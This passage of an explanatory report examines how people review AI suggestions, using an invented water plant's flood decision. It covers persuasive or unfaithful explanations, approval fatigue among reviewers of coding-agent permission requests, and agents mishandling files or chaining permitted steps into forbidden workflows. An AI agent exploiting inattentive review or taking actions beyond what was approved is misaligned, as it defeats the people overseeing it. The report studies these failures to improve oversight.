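A more radical approach is to make no recommendation. Miller imagines two wise friends: Bluster, who always gives an answer and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster, because it draws people's attention to one option and offers little on the alternatives if they disagree. Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which gives evidence for and against whichever options the person wants to consider. Miller intends it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. A flood at the plant fits this description if the operator can wait for more information.

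When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three people in an audience of over 100 preferred Bluster. But preferences are a poor guide to which display works, so the idea needed a test.

Le and colleagues provided one with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI's prediction was wrong for half of the houses. To measure the evidence, the researchers used the *weight of evidence*, which for a feature *x* and an option *h* is

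log [ *P*(*x* given *h*) / *P*(*x* given any other option) ]

A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it. For example, if a poor location is three times as common among low-priced houses as among the rest, it supports "low" with a weight of log 3. Each participant saw one of three displays. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

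| Display | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a right prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the predicted price only, without naming it | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for all three prices, no prediction | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

Hiding the prediction and showing evidence for every option gave the best results. Showing the reasons for one option without saying which option they supported gave the worst, and people often ignored those reasons because they were hard to interpret. A plant would make this mistake if it hid the KEEP suggestion but still showed a chart of the features behind it.

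When people saw evidence for all three prices instead of the ordinary recommendation, they were about 21 percentage points less likely to agree with wrong predictions, but about 7 points more likely to disagree with right ones. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction then chose the right price, this display would produce more correct answers than the ordinary recommendation only if the AI were wrong more than about 24% of the time.

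*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. 375 people in Germany used 20 facts about each of four individuals to estimate the probability that the individual earned more than the median income. People who could click buttons to see the evidence for and against had an average Brier score of 0.230 (lower is better), compared with 0.200 for people with no AI and 0.173 for people who saw only the AI's recommendation. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the evidence made the estimates worse, but it also gives no sign that the evidence improved them.

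Several differences could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues displayed evidence automatically, while Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it, and only 63% opened it in every round. Kornowicz's AI was wrong in 5 of 20 cases (25%), close to the error rate at which the benefit in Le and colleagues' study would disappear. People with access to the evidence also seemed to think less about the facts themselves. When they described how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 of the 20 facts, compared with 3.1 for people without AI.

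A more serious problem for inputs far from any past case is that the evidence itself can be wrong. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, all the evidence favoured a medium price and some counted strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the actual price was high.

At the plant, the weight of evidence would be almost meaningless at 90 NTU. Suppose the system assumes, as Le and colleagues' model did, that each feature follows a bell curve for each option. In the invented records, turbidity averages 15 NTU on KEEP days, with a standard deviation of 8, and 30 NTU on SWITCH days. The result then depends on how much turbidity varies on SWITCH days:

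| Standard deviation on SWITCH days (invented) | Weight of evidence for KEEP at 90 NTU | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 NTU | −15.8 | About 7 million to one against KEEP |
| 5 NTU | +27.6 | About a trillion to one for KEEP |

Both bell curves make 90 NTU practically impossible. The formula compares these two tiny probabilities, so a small change in the estimated spread reverses a conclusion that seemed overwhelming. The display can avoid this by leaving out evidence from any feature outside the recorded range. It could still list facts that someone has checked, such as a laboratory result or the state of the filters, under the action each one supports.

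### Written reasons from language models

A language model can argue convincingly for KEEP at 90 NTU as easily as at 12 NTU. A distance of 5.02 stands out beside the usual 0.4, but a written explanation may sound the same even when the input is far from every past case.

Written reasons can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility* (whether people find it coherent) from its *faithfulness* (whether it reflects the process that produced the answer). A readable, persuasive explanation can be unfaithful, and it may then give people unjustified confidence.

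Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps people who have information the model lacks. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI, a version of Google's Gemini, both had each candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest effect on whether hiring the candidate was correct. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. In every round, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's.

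| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People used what they alone knew, but less so when they could read the AI's reasoning. Shortening the reasoning made little difference. The smaller gain in accuracy among people who read the reasoning may be partly harmless, because the reasoning had already raised their accuracy modestly in the first 20 rounds, leaving less room to improve. But they also agreed with the AI more in the second half, when they had good grounds to overrule it.

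This result gives reason to doubt that judging first will protect an operator from a persuasive explanation. It also closely matches the case of the veteran at the invented plant who remembers a flood from before the records began. The veteran's memory is the best evidence available, but a fluent argument for KEEP could lead the veteran to give that memory too little weight. However, the hiring task was artificial, and Chen and colleagues note that experts might be less or more susceptible.

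Doctors and medical students had the same problem in Kayser, Menzat and colleagues' *Fool Me Once?* (2024), where 85 of them each examined 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice came with no explanation, with a heat map of the important areas, with a written explanation, or with both. When the advice was wrong, people with only the written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with the heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both.

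Wrong advice was especially dangerous when the accompanying text contained mostly correct medical information, because people were then about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. A description of an X-ray can be accurate and still lead to the wrong diagnosis. Similarly, a paragraph about the flood could correctly report that the filters are clean and the water is cold, then wrongly conclude that the plant can treat it.

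Participants liked the written explanations best and the heat maps least. They thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although all versions were equally accurate. Kayser and colleagues found that combining text with a heat map worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. This suggests that people benefit from having something to check the text against.

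Past cases and other evidence could serve that purpose, if people look at them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren and colleagues, 2026), which also forms part of Sun's thesis, asked non-experts to judge factual claims and an AI's verdicts on them. Participants could easily open the evidence behind each verdict. They opened it less often when they also had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. When an input is far from any past case, a smooth explanation may give people no sign that they should check the evidence.

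The safest course at the plant is therefore to show no free-form argument for the suggestion when the input is far from past cases. Engineers can instead write fixed sentences and let the system fill in the measurements, as in the warnings described earlier. These sentences can still be wrong, but they prevent the system from generating new reasons to trust KEEP.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

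People who supervise AI agents face similar decisions many times an hour. An *agent* carries out a task by itself, for instance by running commands and editing files, and may have to ask permission before some steps. Each request is a suggestion, and the reviewer often sees little besides the command.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the programming agent's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure does not prove that users are careless. To test how carefully people review requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

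An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so adding their review to the automated check would have made almost no difference.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so the company had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than most users. Even so, the decline over a session resembles the alarm fatigue described earlier, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue*. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

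Users reject 39% of the plans that the same agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan describes a whole piece of work, comes up less often and gives the user more to judge. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a user may reject a harmless plan to get a different design. But they suggest that users give more attention to a few substantial decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

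The content of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users did not review the agent's actions individually, often because they had turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the code in that file will do.

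Even a full description of an action is sometimes not enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action, for example in earlier steps. Each step may look acceptable while the sequence does something the user would never have approved.

Researchers have proposed permission requests that focus on consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) groups permissions by everyday effects, such as spending money, sending messages, deleting things and accessing private information. Its requests describe the action without recommending approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether the user can undo the action.

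Likewise, in the invented plant, a request to "close valve 3" gives the operator less to judge than "switch the town to reservoir water; you can switch back within an hour". The screen should also show the consequence of KEEP, because treated water can't be recalled once it has reached people's homes.

*Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust, so a system should be careful about learning from it. This matters even more when the system draws its suggestions from past cases. If a tired operator accepts KEEP at 45 NTU without thinking, the log gains a KEEP case that will support the same suggestion the next time the river rises. The plant should record whether the operator decided before or after seeing the suggestion, and engineers should give less weight to actions that merely repeated the suggestion.

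## Deciding to follow, replace or withhold the suggestion

After seeing the warning and the past cases, the operator of the invented water plant can follow KEEP, replace it with SWITCH, or hold the decision until more information arrives. The best choice depends on how likely KEEP is to be right and how much harm each mistake would do, so an operator can reasonably decide against KEEP even while believing it would probably work.

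### A rule from expected cost

Suppose the plant's managers assign a loss to each possible result, in any unit they like. The loss is 100 for keeping the river intake open when the plant can't treat the water, 10 for switching to the reservoir unnecessarily, and 3 for holding the decision for a laboratory test. Assume for now that the test shows for certain whether the plant can treat the water, and that waiting for it does no harm.

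Let *p* be the probability that KEEP is right. KEEP is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 100 × (1 − *p*). SWITCH is unnecessary with probability *p*, so its expected cost is 10 × *p*. The test costs 3 whether or not KEEP is right.

KEEP has a lower expected loss than the test when 100 × (1 − *p*) is less than 3, which means *p* is above 0.97. SWITCH has a lower expected loss than the test when 10 × *p* is less than 3, which means *p* is below 0.30. Between those values, the operator should test.

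| Chance that KEEP is right | Cost of KEEP | Cost of SWITCH | Cost of testing | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.9 | 3 | KEEP |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 3 | Test |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 3 | Test |
| 0.20 | 80 | 2 | 3 | SWITCH |

If no test is available, KEEP and SWITCH have the same expected loss when *p* is 100/110, or about 0.91. The operator should therefore switch even if KEEP has a 90% chance of being right, because a wrong KEEP causes ten times the loss of a wrong SWITCH.

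The thresholds depend only on the costs. If a wrong KEEP cost only 20, following it would be best whenever *p* was above 0.85. A fixed certainty threshold, like those in the patent by Hazard and colleagues, can therefore suit one decision and be badly wrong for another.

### Finding a value for *p*

Suppose the system's suggestions have been right for 98% of ordinary inputs. Engineers measured that 98% on water between 5 and 40 NTU, so it is not an estimate of how often KEEP works at 90 NTU. If the operator used it anyway and set *p* to 0.98, KEEP would have an expected cost of 2, less than the cost of the test, and under the rule, the operator would follow it.

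An accuracy figure that includes far inputs can be just as misleading. If one input in a hundred is far, a system that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs and wrong on every far one still scores 98% overall.

The operator also cannot use the action probability of KEEP (100%) or the conformal p-value (0.005) as *p*, because neither measures the chance that KEEP is right.

The operator doesn't need an exact value for *p*. They should test if they think it is between 0.30 and 0.97, and that range covers most honest estimates for a flood nobody has recorded. Following KEEP requires much stronger evidence. The plant has no past cases with comparable water, and it would need 99 independent ones, all treated successfully, to be 95% confident that KEEP fails less than 3% of the time.

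An operator who has no idea what *p* is can compare each option's worst result instead. KEEP could cost up to 100 and SWITCH up to 10, but the test never costs more than 3.

### Withholding while the plant keeps running

An operator who withholds the suggestion has not stopped the plant, which goes on drawing from the river unless someone closes the intake. So the operator has to choose what the plant will do during the wait. (When the system abstains, the operator faces the same choice without seeing a suggestion.)

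The cost of 3 for testing left this out. Suppose the test takes two hours, and each hour of river water costs 10 if the plant can't treat it, while each hour on the reservoir costs 1 if the switch was unnecessary. At even odds (*p* = 0.5), the expected costs are:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test with the river intake open | 3 + 20 × 0.5 | 13 |
| Test while on the reservoir | 3 + 2 × 0.5 | 4 |
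| Switch without testing | 10 × 0.5 | 5 |

Waiting with the intake open is the worst of these, although it may feel the most cautious because the operator has changed nothing. With these costs, waiting on the reservoir is better whenever *p* is below 0.91. Including the cost of delay moves the other thresholds only slightly. The operator should follow KEEP when *p* is above about 0.96 and switch without testing when it is below about 0.38.

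Switching to the reservoir is also the plant's natural *safe default*, the action it takes when nobody has made a decision. An unnecessary switch does limited harm and, unlike a wrong KEEP, is easy to reverse. Shutting off the supply would not be safe, because the town needs water. But if the reservoir were nearly empty, switching could leave the town without water in a few days, and the penalty of 10 would be far too low. The system should therefore check the reservoir level before it treats SWITCH as the default.

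If the operator doesn't respond, it is reasonable for the plant to switch by itself when a reading is far outside the recorded range, as long as the operator can reverse the switch. Switching automatically for every unusual reading would be a poor response. Even at the stricter threshold of 0.005, the plant gets about seven false flags on an ordinary day, and switching for each could cost up to 70.

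A decision to hold also needs a time limit, or it can turn into a decision nobody made. The operator at the plant could enter it as an order:

> Use the reservoir. Test a river sample for treatability. Decide again by 16:00. If there is no result by then, stay on the reservoir and call the duty manager.

### What to find out first

Information is worth getting only if it could change the action. A more precise temperature reading would be worth nothing if the operator would do the same at 4 °C and 5 °C. At even odds, an operator without a test would switch, at an expected loss of 5, so a perfect test is worth at most 5. The most any test could be worth at this plant is about 9.1, when *p* is 0.91 and the expected loss without a test is highest.

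The operator should start with inexpensive checks that could remove the whole problem. The river may not be at 90 NTU, since dirt on a sensor can produce a high reading. Suppose one in five readings this extreme comes from a dirty sensor. Checking with a handheld meter, at a cost of 0.2, would then make the laboratory test unnecessary one time in five, which saves 0.6 on average. The operator should also confirm that the reservoir is available before deciding whether to use it.

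After that, the most useful information is what the records lack. A laboratory can test the plant's treatment directly by adding coagulant to a sample of today's water and seeing whether it clears. Another plant on the same river may have treated this water an hour ago.

Real tests are sometimes wrong, and a mediocre one may not be worth waiting for. If this test passed untreatable water one time in 20, that error would add 2.5 to the expected cost at even odds. The expected cost of testing would then be 5.5 even if the wait did no harm, so the operator should switch without testing.

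A second opinion is another test, and it helps most when it is independent. A colleague who has heard "the system suggested KEEP and I agree" is likely to anchor on that answer, so the operator should describe the conditions and ask for the colleague's view before sharing the suggestion or their own opinion. A second model trained on the same records is a weak check because those records include no floods.

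Under the EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt. The rule depends on the type of system, not on how unusual the input is. A plant could adapt the idea and use fewer second checks by requiring one only when an input is far from past cases and the wrong action would be expensive.

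### What justifies replacing the suggestion

To replace KEEP with SWITCH when a test is available, the operator needs evidence that brings *p* below the lower threshold. The best evidence is information the system doesn't have. The veteran may remember the filters clogging in an earlier flood, or the operator may know about a solvent spill upstream.

Suppose KEEP is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the operator then learns something that is four times as likely to be true if KEEP is wrong as if it is right. The chance that KEEP is right falls to 1 in 5, so SWITCH now has an expected cost of 2 and the test is not worth running.

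An operator's unease alone doesn't show that KEEP will fail today. If the operator is just as uneasy on days when KEEP turns out well as on days when it fails, the unease carries no information about today. It is still a good reason to look for such information, and testing takes much less effort than arguing about whose instinct to trust. Experienced people do sometimes notice things they can't put into words. To find out whether its operators do, the plant can record their unease before the outcome is known and check later whether it predicted failures.

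The distance from past cases is a measured fact, unlike a feeling of unease, and it justifies setting the suggestion aside even if the operator has no special knowledge of floods. It doesn't show that KEEP is wrong, so it is a better reason to hold and test than to make a final SWITCH. If no test is possible, it supports the safe default.

Operators may also overestimate their own judgement. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, expect that experts estimating how AI would affect their decisions will overrate their unaided accuracy and overlook many cases where the AI would correct them. Hindsight makes this worse, because experts whom an AI has led into an error may wrongly believe they would never have made it on their own.

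Lehner and Yeo mainly study blame, which can change the consequences a decision-maker responds to. In their illustrative example, using AI to help read cancer scans raises the share of cancers clinicians find from 72.5% to 80%, and the share of healthy patients they correctly clear from 77.5% to 80%. The expected value to the clinic, counting only the diagnoses, rises from 0.18 to 0.40.

In Lehner and Yeo's invented example, the AI also causes clinicians to miss cancer in one patient in a hundred whom they would have diagnosed correctly alone. Lehner and Yeo assume that reviews discover 80% of these misses and that each discovery costs the clinic a lot, for example through lawsuits. The AI also helps clinicians find cancer in 2.5 patients in a hundred whom they would otherwise have missed, but almost nobody notices, because nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. Including these effects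 reduces the value of using the AI to 0.15, below the value of working without it, so the clinic would be better off without the AI even though its patients would be worse off. It is plausible that real clinics also notice the misses an AI causes more often than the ones it prevents.

The same thing can happen with a single suggestion, and in either direction. Suppose managers at the plant excuse an operator who followed the system into a mistake but complain loudly about unnecessary switches. To the operator, a wrong KEEP might then cost 20 instead of 100, and following the suggestion would seem best whenever *p* was above 0.85. Managers can avoid moving the threshold unintentionally by judging a decision on what the operator knew at the time, and by asking for a reason whichever action the operator chooses. If only overriding the system requires a written explanation, a busy operator has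 an extra incentive to follow it.

### What to record

The record should let someone who wasn't there understand the decision. An entry for today's flood could look like this:

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Input | 90 NTU, 4 °C; handheld meter reads 92 NTU |
| Suggestion | KEEP |
| Distance | 5.02 to the nearest case; 95% of ordinary readings are within 0.8 |
| Past cases shown | A, B and C |
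| Choice | Reservoir during laboratory test |
| Reason | No past case above 40 NTU |
| Outcome | Pending; result due by 16:00 |

The operator should write down the reason for the decision before the outcome is known, because hindsight can change how people remember it. The record should also include the past cases shown on the screen, since the system may retrieve different ones as its records grow. Without them, nobody could later tell whether the display had misled the operator.

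The AI Act will require some of this for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that such systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page. Six months may be enough to investigate an accident, but floods like today's might be ten years apart. If a plant deleted its logs after six months, its operators would have no more past cases to consult in the next flood than they have now.

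### Turning a decision into a past case

Today's decision could become the plant's first case near 90 NTU, and it would have far more influence than any existing record. At 4 °C, any reading above about 65 NTU would be closer to the new case than to case A, so today's decision would determine the suggestion for every cold flood above that level.

Suppose the operator had kept the intake open out of habit and the plant had stored KEEP straight away. When the river reached 88 NTU the next day, the nearest case would be only 0.2 away, well within the 0.8 limit for a close match. The system would suggest KEEP again, with an apparently excellent precedent and no message that the nearest case was distant, before anyone knew whether the first decision had been right.

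An unverified SWITCH causes a problem that is harder to notice. The system would suggest SWITCH in later floods, operators would follow it, and nobody would learn whether the plant could have treated the river water. If it could, each flood would add an unnecessary cost of 10. A laboratory test prevents this because it shows whether KEEP would have worked even though the operator didn't try it. The result can inform later decisions, which is a reason to take a sample even when the operator has already decided to switch.

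The plant should keep a decision out of the candidate cases until someone has verified it. Verifying KEEP requires measuring the treated water and inspecting the filters after the flood, since damage may appear late. Verifying SWITCH requires testing the river water. Until then, the system can show the entry to operators, labelled "An operator switched at 90 NTU; result not yet known", without using it to produce suggestions.

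Each flood should also count as one case. If the plant stored each of the 360 readings from a six-hour flood as a separate case, the hundred nearest cases could all come from that flood, and a unanimous vote among them would reflect only one event.

### What European and American rules require

None of the official rules examined here currently requires a system to alert its operator when an input is outside its known range. The FDA's guidance comes closest, but it isn't binding. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and the aviation rules are still proposals.

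#### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest requirements cover *high-risk* systems, which include the safety components in water supply listed in Annex III. A system that helps decide whether river water is fit to treat would probably qualify. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Selling the plant's system as a way to save on pumping costs would therefore not necessarily exempt it.

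The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires instructions for use that give the system's tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. When appropriate, the instructions must also specify the input data. A manual could satisfy this by stating that engineers tested the system on water between 5 and 40 NTU. The operator would then have to remember that range during a flood and notice that the reading was outside it.

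Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a running system be able to understand its limitations, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article doesn't mention an automatic warning about inputs far from any past case, and it qualifies these duties with "as appropriate and proportionate". Such a warning would still be an obvious way to help the overseers, and a regulator might one day decide that a system without one doesn't meet the requirement. The Commission has to write guidelines on applying both articles, which could make this clearer.

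Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on AI providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the context in which people use it cause this bias. The experiments on general warnings described earlier support their concern.

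Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation controls the input data, it must also make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is close to a duty to watch for unusual inputs, but a plant can't make the data from a flood representative, and the article doesn't require anyone to alert the operator. If the organisation has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must report this and suspend use. Discovering that the system would suggest KEEP at 900 NTU could be such a reason.

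The July amendment postponed all these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private plant could install a system in 2027 and run it unchanged for years without meeting these requirements.

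#### The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published new guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It replaced 2022 guidance that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, said added unnecessary conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

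In its guidance, the FDA explains which software is not regulated as a medical device. Under American law, one condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. For software to meet this condition, the FDA recommends that its output show what is known and unknown about the patient, such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values."

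A patient whose blood pressure was higher than any in the software's data would seem to fit that description, but one with an unusual combination of ordinary values might not, even though they could be just as far from every past case. Developers may also use other approaches that let professionals review the basis for a suggestion. This recommendation doesn't cover a system that reads X-rays, because software that analyses medical images remains a device whatever it displays.

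The decision also depends on how much time the operator has. The FDA doesn't accept that professionals can independently review a recommendation for a critical, urgent decision, because they are unlikely to have time. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems may be exempt from device regulation, but software that predicts them within the next 24 hours is not. Similarly, if a water plant operator has two minutes to act, a detailed display of past cases won't help much, and the plant depends on having chosen a good default in advance.

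#### EASA's proposals for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI that assists pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to AI in aircraft. Instead, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules.

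EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, and a second proposal was due in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also published a proposed third version of its guidance, the AI Concept Paper.

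EASA (2026) summarises this work for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. It expects evidence that a system performs safely within a declared *operational domain*, the conditions for which its developers designed it. It also expects a workable human role, including alerts, override and recovery, and warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants where the domain's boundaries lie and whether testing covered abnormal and extreme conditions.

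A declared domain and alerts are the right basis for a warning about far inputs, since the system can compare each input with the domain. But the summary lists the two separately and doesn't state that an input outside the domain must trigger an alert.

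## Testing whether the explanations improve decisions

Once a plant has recorded decisions with known outcomes, it can test whether its display helps. A good test compares the operator alone, the system alone, the operator with the bare suggestion, and the operator with the suggestion plus one explanation factor, such as a warning or a list of past cases. Without the bare suggestion as a comparison, researchers may credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the suggestion. They also need results for the operator and the system working alone to tell whether the review is worth doing.

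Testing nine factors one at a time would require nine groups, plus one that sees only the suggestion. With that many comparisons, chance alone would often make one factor look effective. A plant should test the two or three factors it is most likely to use and decide on the comparisons before it sees any results.

### An average that hides harm

Suppose the invented water plant tests a new display on 1,000 reviews, of which 900 are close to a past case and 100 are far from any. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

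| Condition (invented) | Near inputs | Far inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 85% | 65% | 83.0% |
| System alone | 93% | 50% | 88.7% |
| Operator with the bare suggestion | 92% | 60% | 88.8% |
| Operator with the new display | 94% | 50% | 89.6% |

In the last column, the new display outperforms the bare suggestion, the operator alone and the system alone. On far inputs, however, it lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%, and operators would do better with no suggestion.

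The display prevents 18 errors on near inputs and causes 10 on far ones, so it does more harm than good if an error on a far input is more than 1.8 times as harmful as an error on a near one. Letting floodwater into the town's supply could easily be that much more harmful than an unnecessary switch on an ordinary day. If the plant kept the display for near inputs and hid the suggestion on far ones, operators might get 91.1% of decisions right. That figure assumes that operators decide as well after the system abstains as they do alone, but the clinicians in the abstention experiment did worse.

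Splitting the far inputs by whether the suggestion was right shows what went wrong. Say the system was right on 50 of the 100:

| Condition (invented, far inputs only) | Followed right suggestions | Followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Bare suggestion | 80% | 60% |
| New display | 90% | 90% |

With the new display, operators accept nearly every suggestion. Accuracy could have fallen just as far if they had instead started rejecting correct suggestions, but the plant would then need the opposite remedy.

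*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved abstract visual puzzles with AI assistance. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants scored 33.67% both before and after they saw an explanation. When it was right, their score fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The experiment gave no evidence that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

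### How many far inputs a test needs

A small test would probably miss the drop from 60% to 50%. The usual formula for the number of judgements in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning that the test would detect a real drop of this size four times out of five. If one review in ten is far, the plant would need about 3,850 ordinary reviews per group to collect 385 far judgements. With 1,000 reviews per group, the chance of detecting the drop is about 30%. If one review in a hundred is far, the plant would need 38,500 reviews per group.

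A practical test includes far inputs much more often than they occur in real use and reports the results for them separately. To estimate overall accuracy, the researchers can weight the two results by their real shares, here 90% for ordinary inputs and 10% for far ones. But operators who see a flood at every second reading will start to expect floods. A second, smaller test with realistic proportions can check whether they still notice a far input after a long run of ordinary ones.

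The figure of 385 also holds only if the judgements are independent, and twenty judgements by one operator are not. The standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of judgements per person and ρ measures how alike one person's judgements are. With 20 far inputs each and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each group needs about 1,117 judgements from 56 operators. The inputs also have to vary, because if all 56 operators judged the same flood, the plant would learn little about other floods.

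Few plants employ 112 operators, so several would probably have to run the test together. This would also help them find far inputs with known answers, since a reading of 90 NTU may be far from one plant's records but well documented at another. Engineers can also hide their own cloudiest records from the system and use them as test inputs, but operators who worked on those days may recognize them.

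### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, measures the lack of synergy mentioned earlier. Across 370 results, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, in standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Neither giving an explanation nor stating the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

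The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues that found both patterns. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. A possible reason is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

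The meta-analysis compared people and AI over whole tasks and did not examine distance from past cases. This finding may therefore not apply to far inputs, even though an experienced operator can be better than the system on them. An operator who is worse than the system on most days but better during floods fits neither group.

A later meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), compared people who saw a suggestion and an explanation with people who saw only the suggestion. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. That is slightly less than one percentage point of accuracy if the standard deviation between people is 10 points.

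Even this may be too generous, because the weaker studies reported the larger benefits:

| Studies or explanations compared | Gain over the bare suggestion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Feature scores or highlights | 0.11 |
| Past examples | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 (not significant) |

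The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly. For past examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.27, so the average effect could be a modest harm or a useful gain. This uncertainty is unsurprising because the results depended heavily on which cases researchers showed and what they presented alongside them.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the pessimism comes partly from how researchers run these experiments. They went back to the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback on whether the participant had been right. Where people got explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). Where people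 got both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), although the uncertainty interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible.

If explanations need feedback to be useful, they are hardest to benefit from on inputs far from any past case, because operators see few such inputs and often never learn the right answer.

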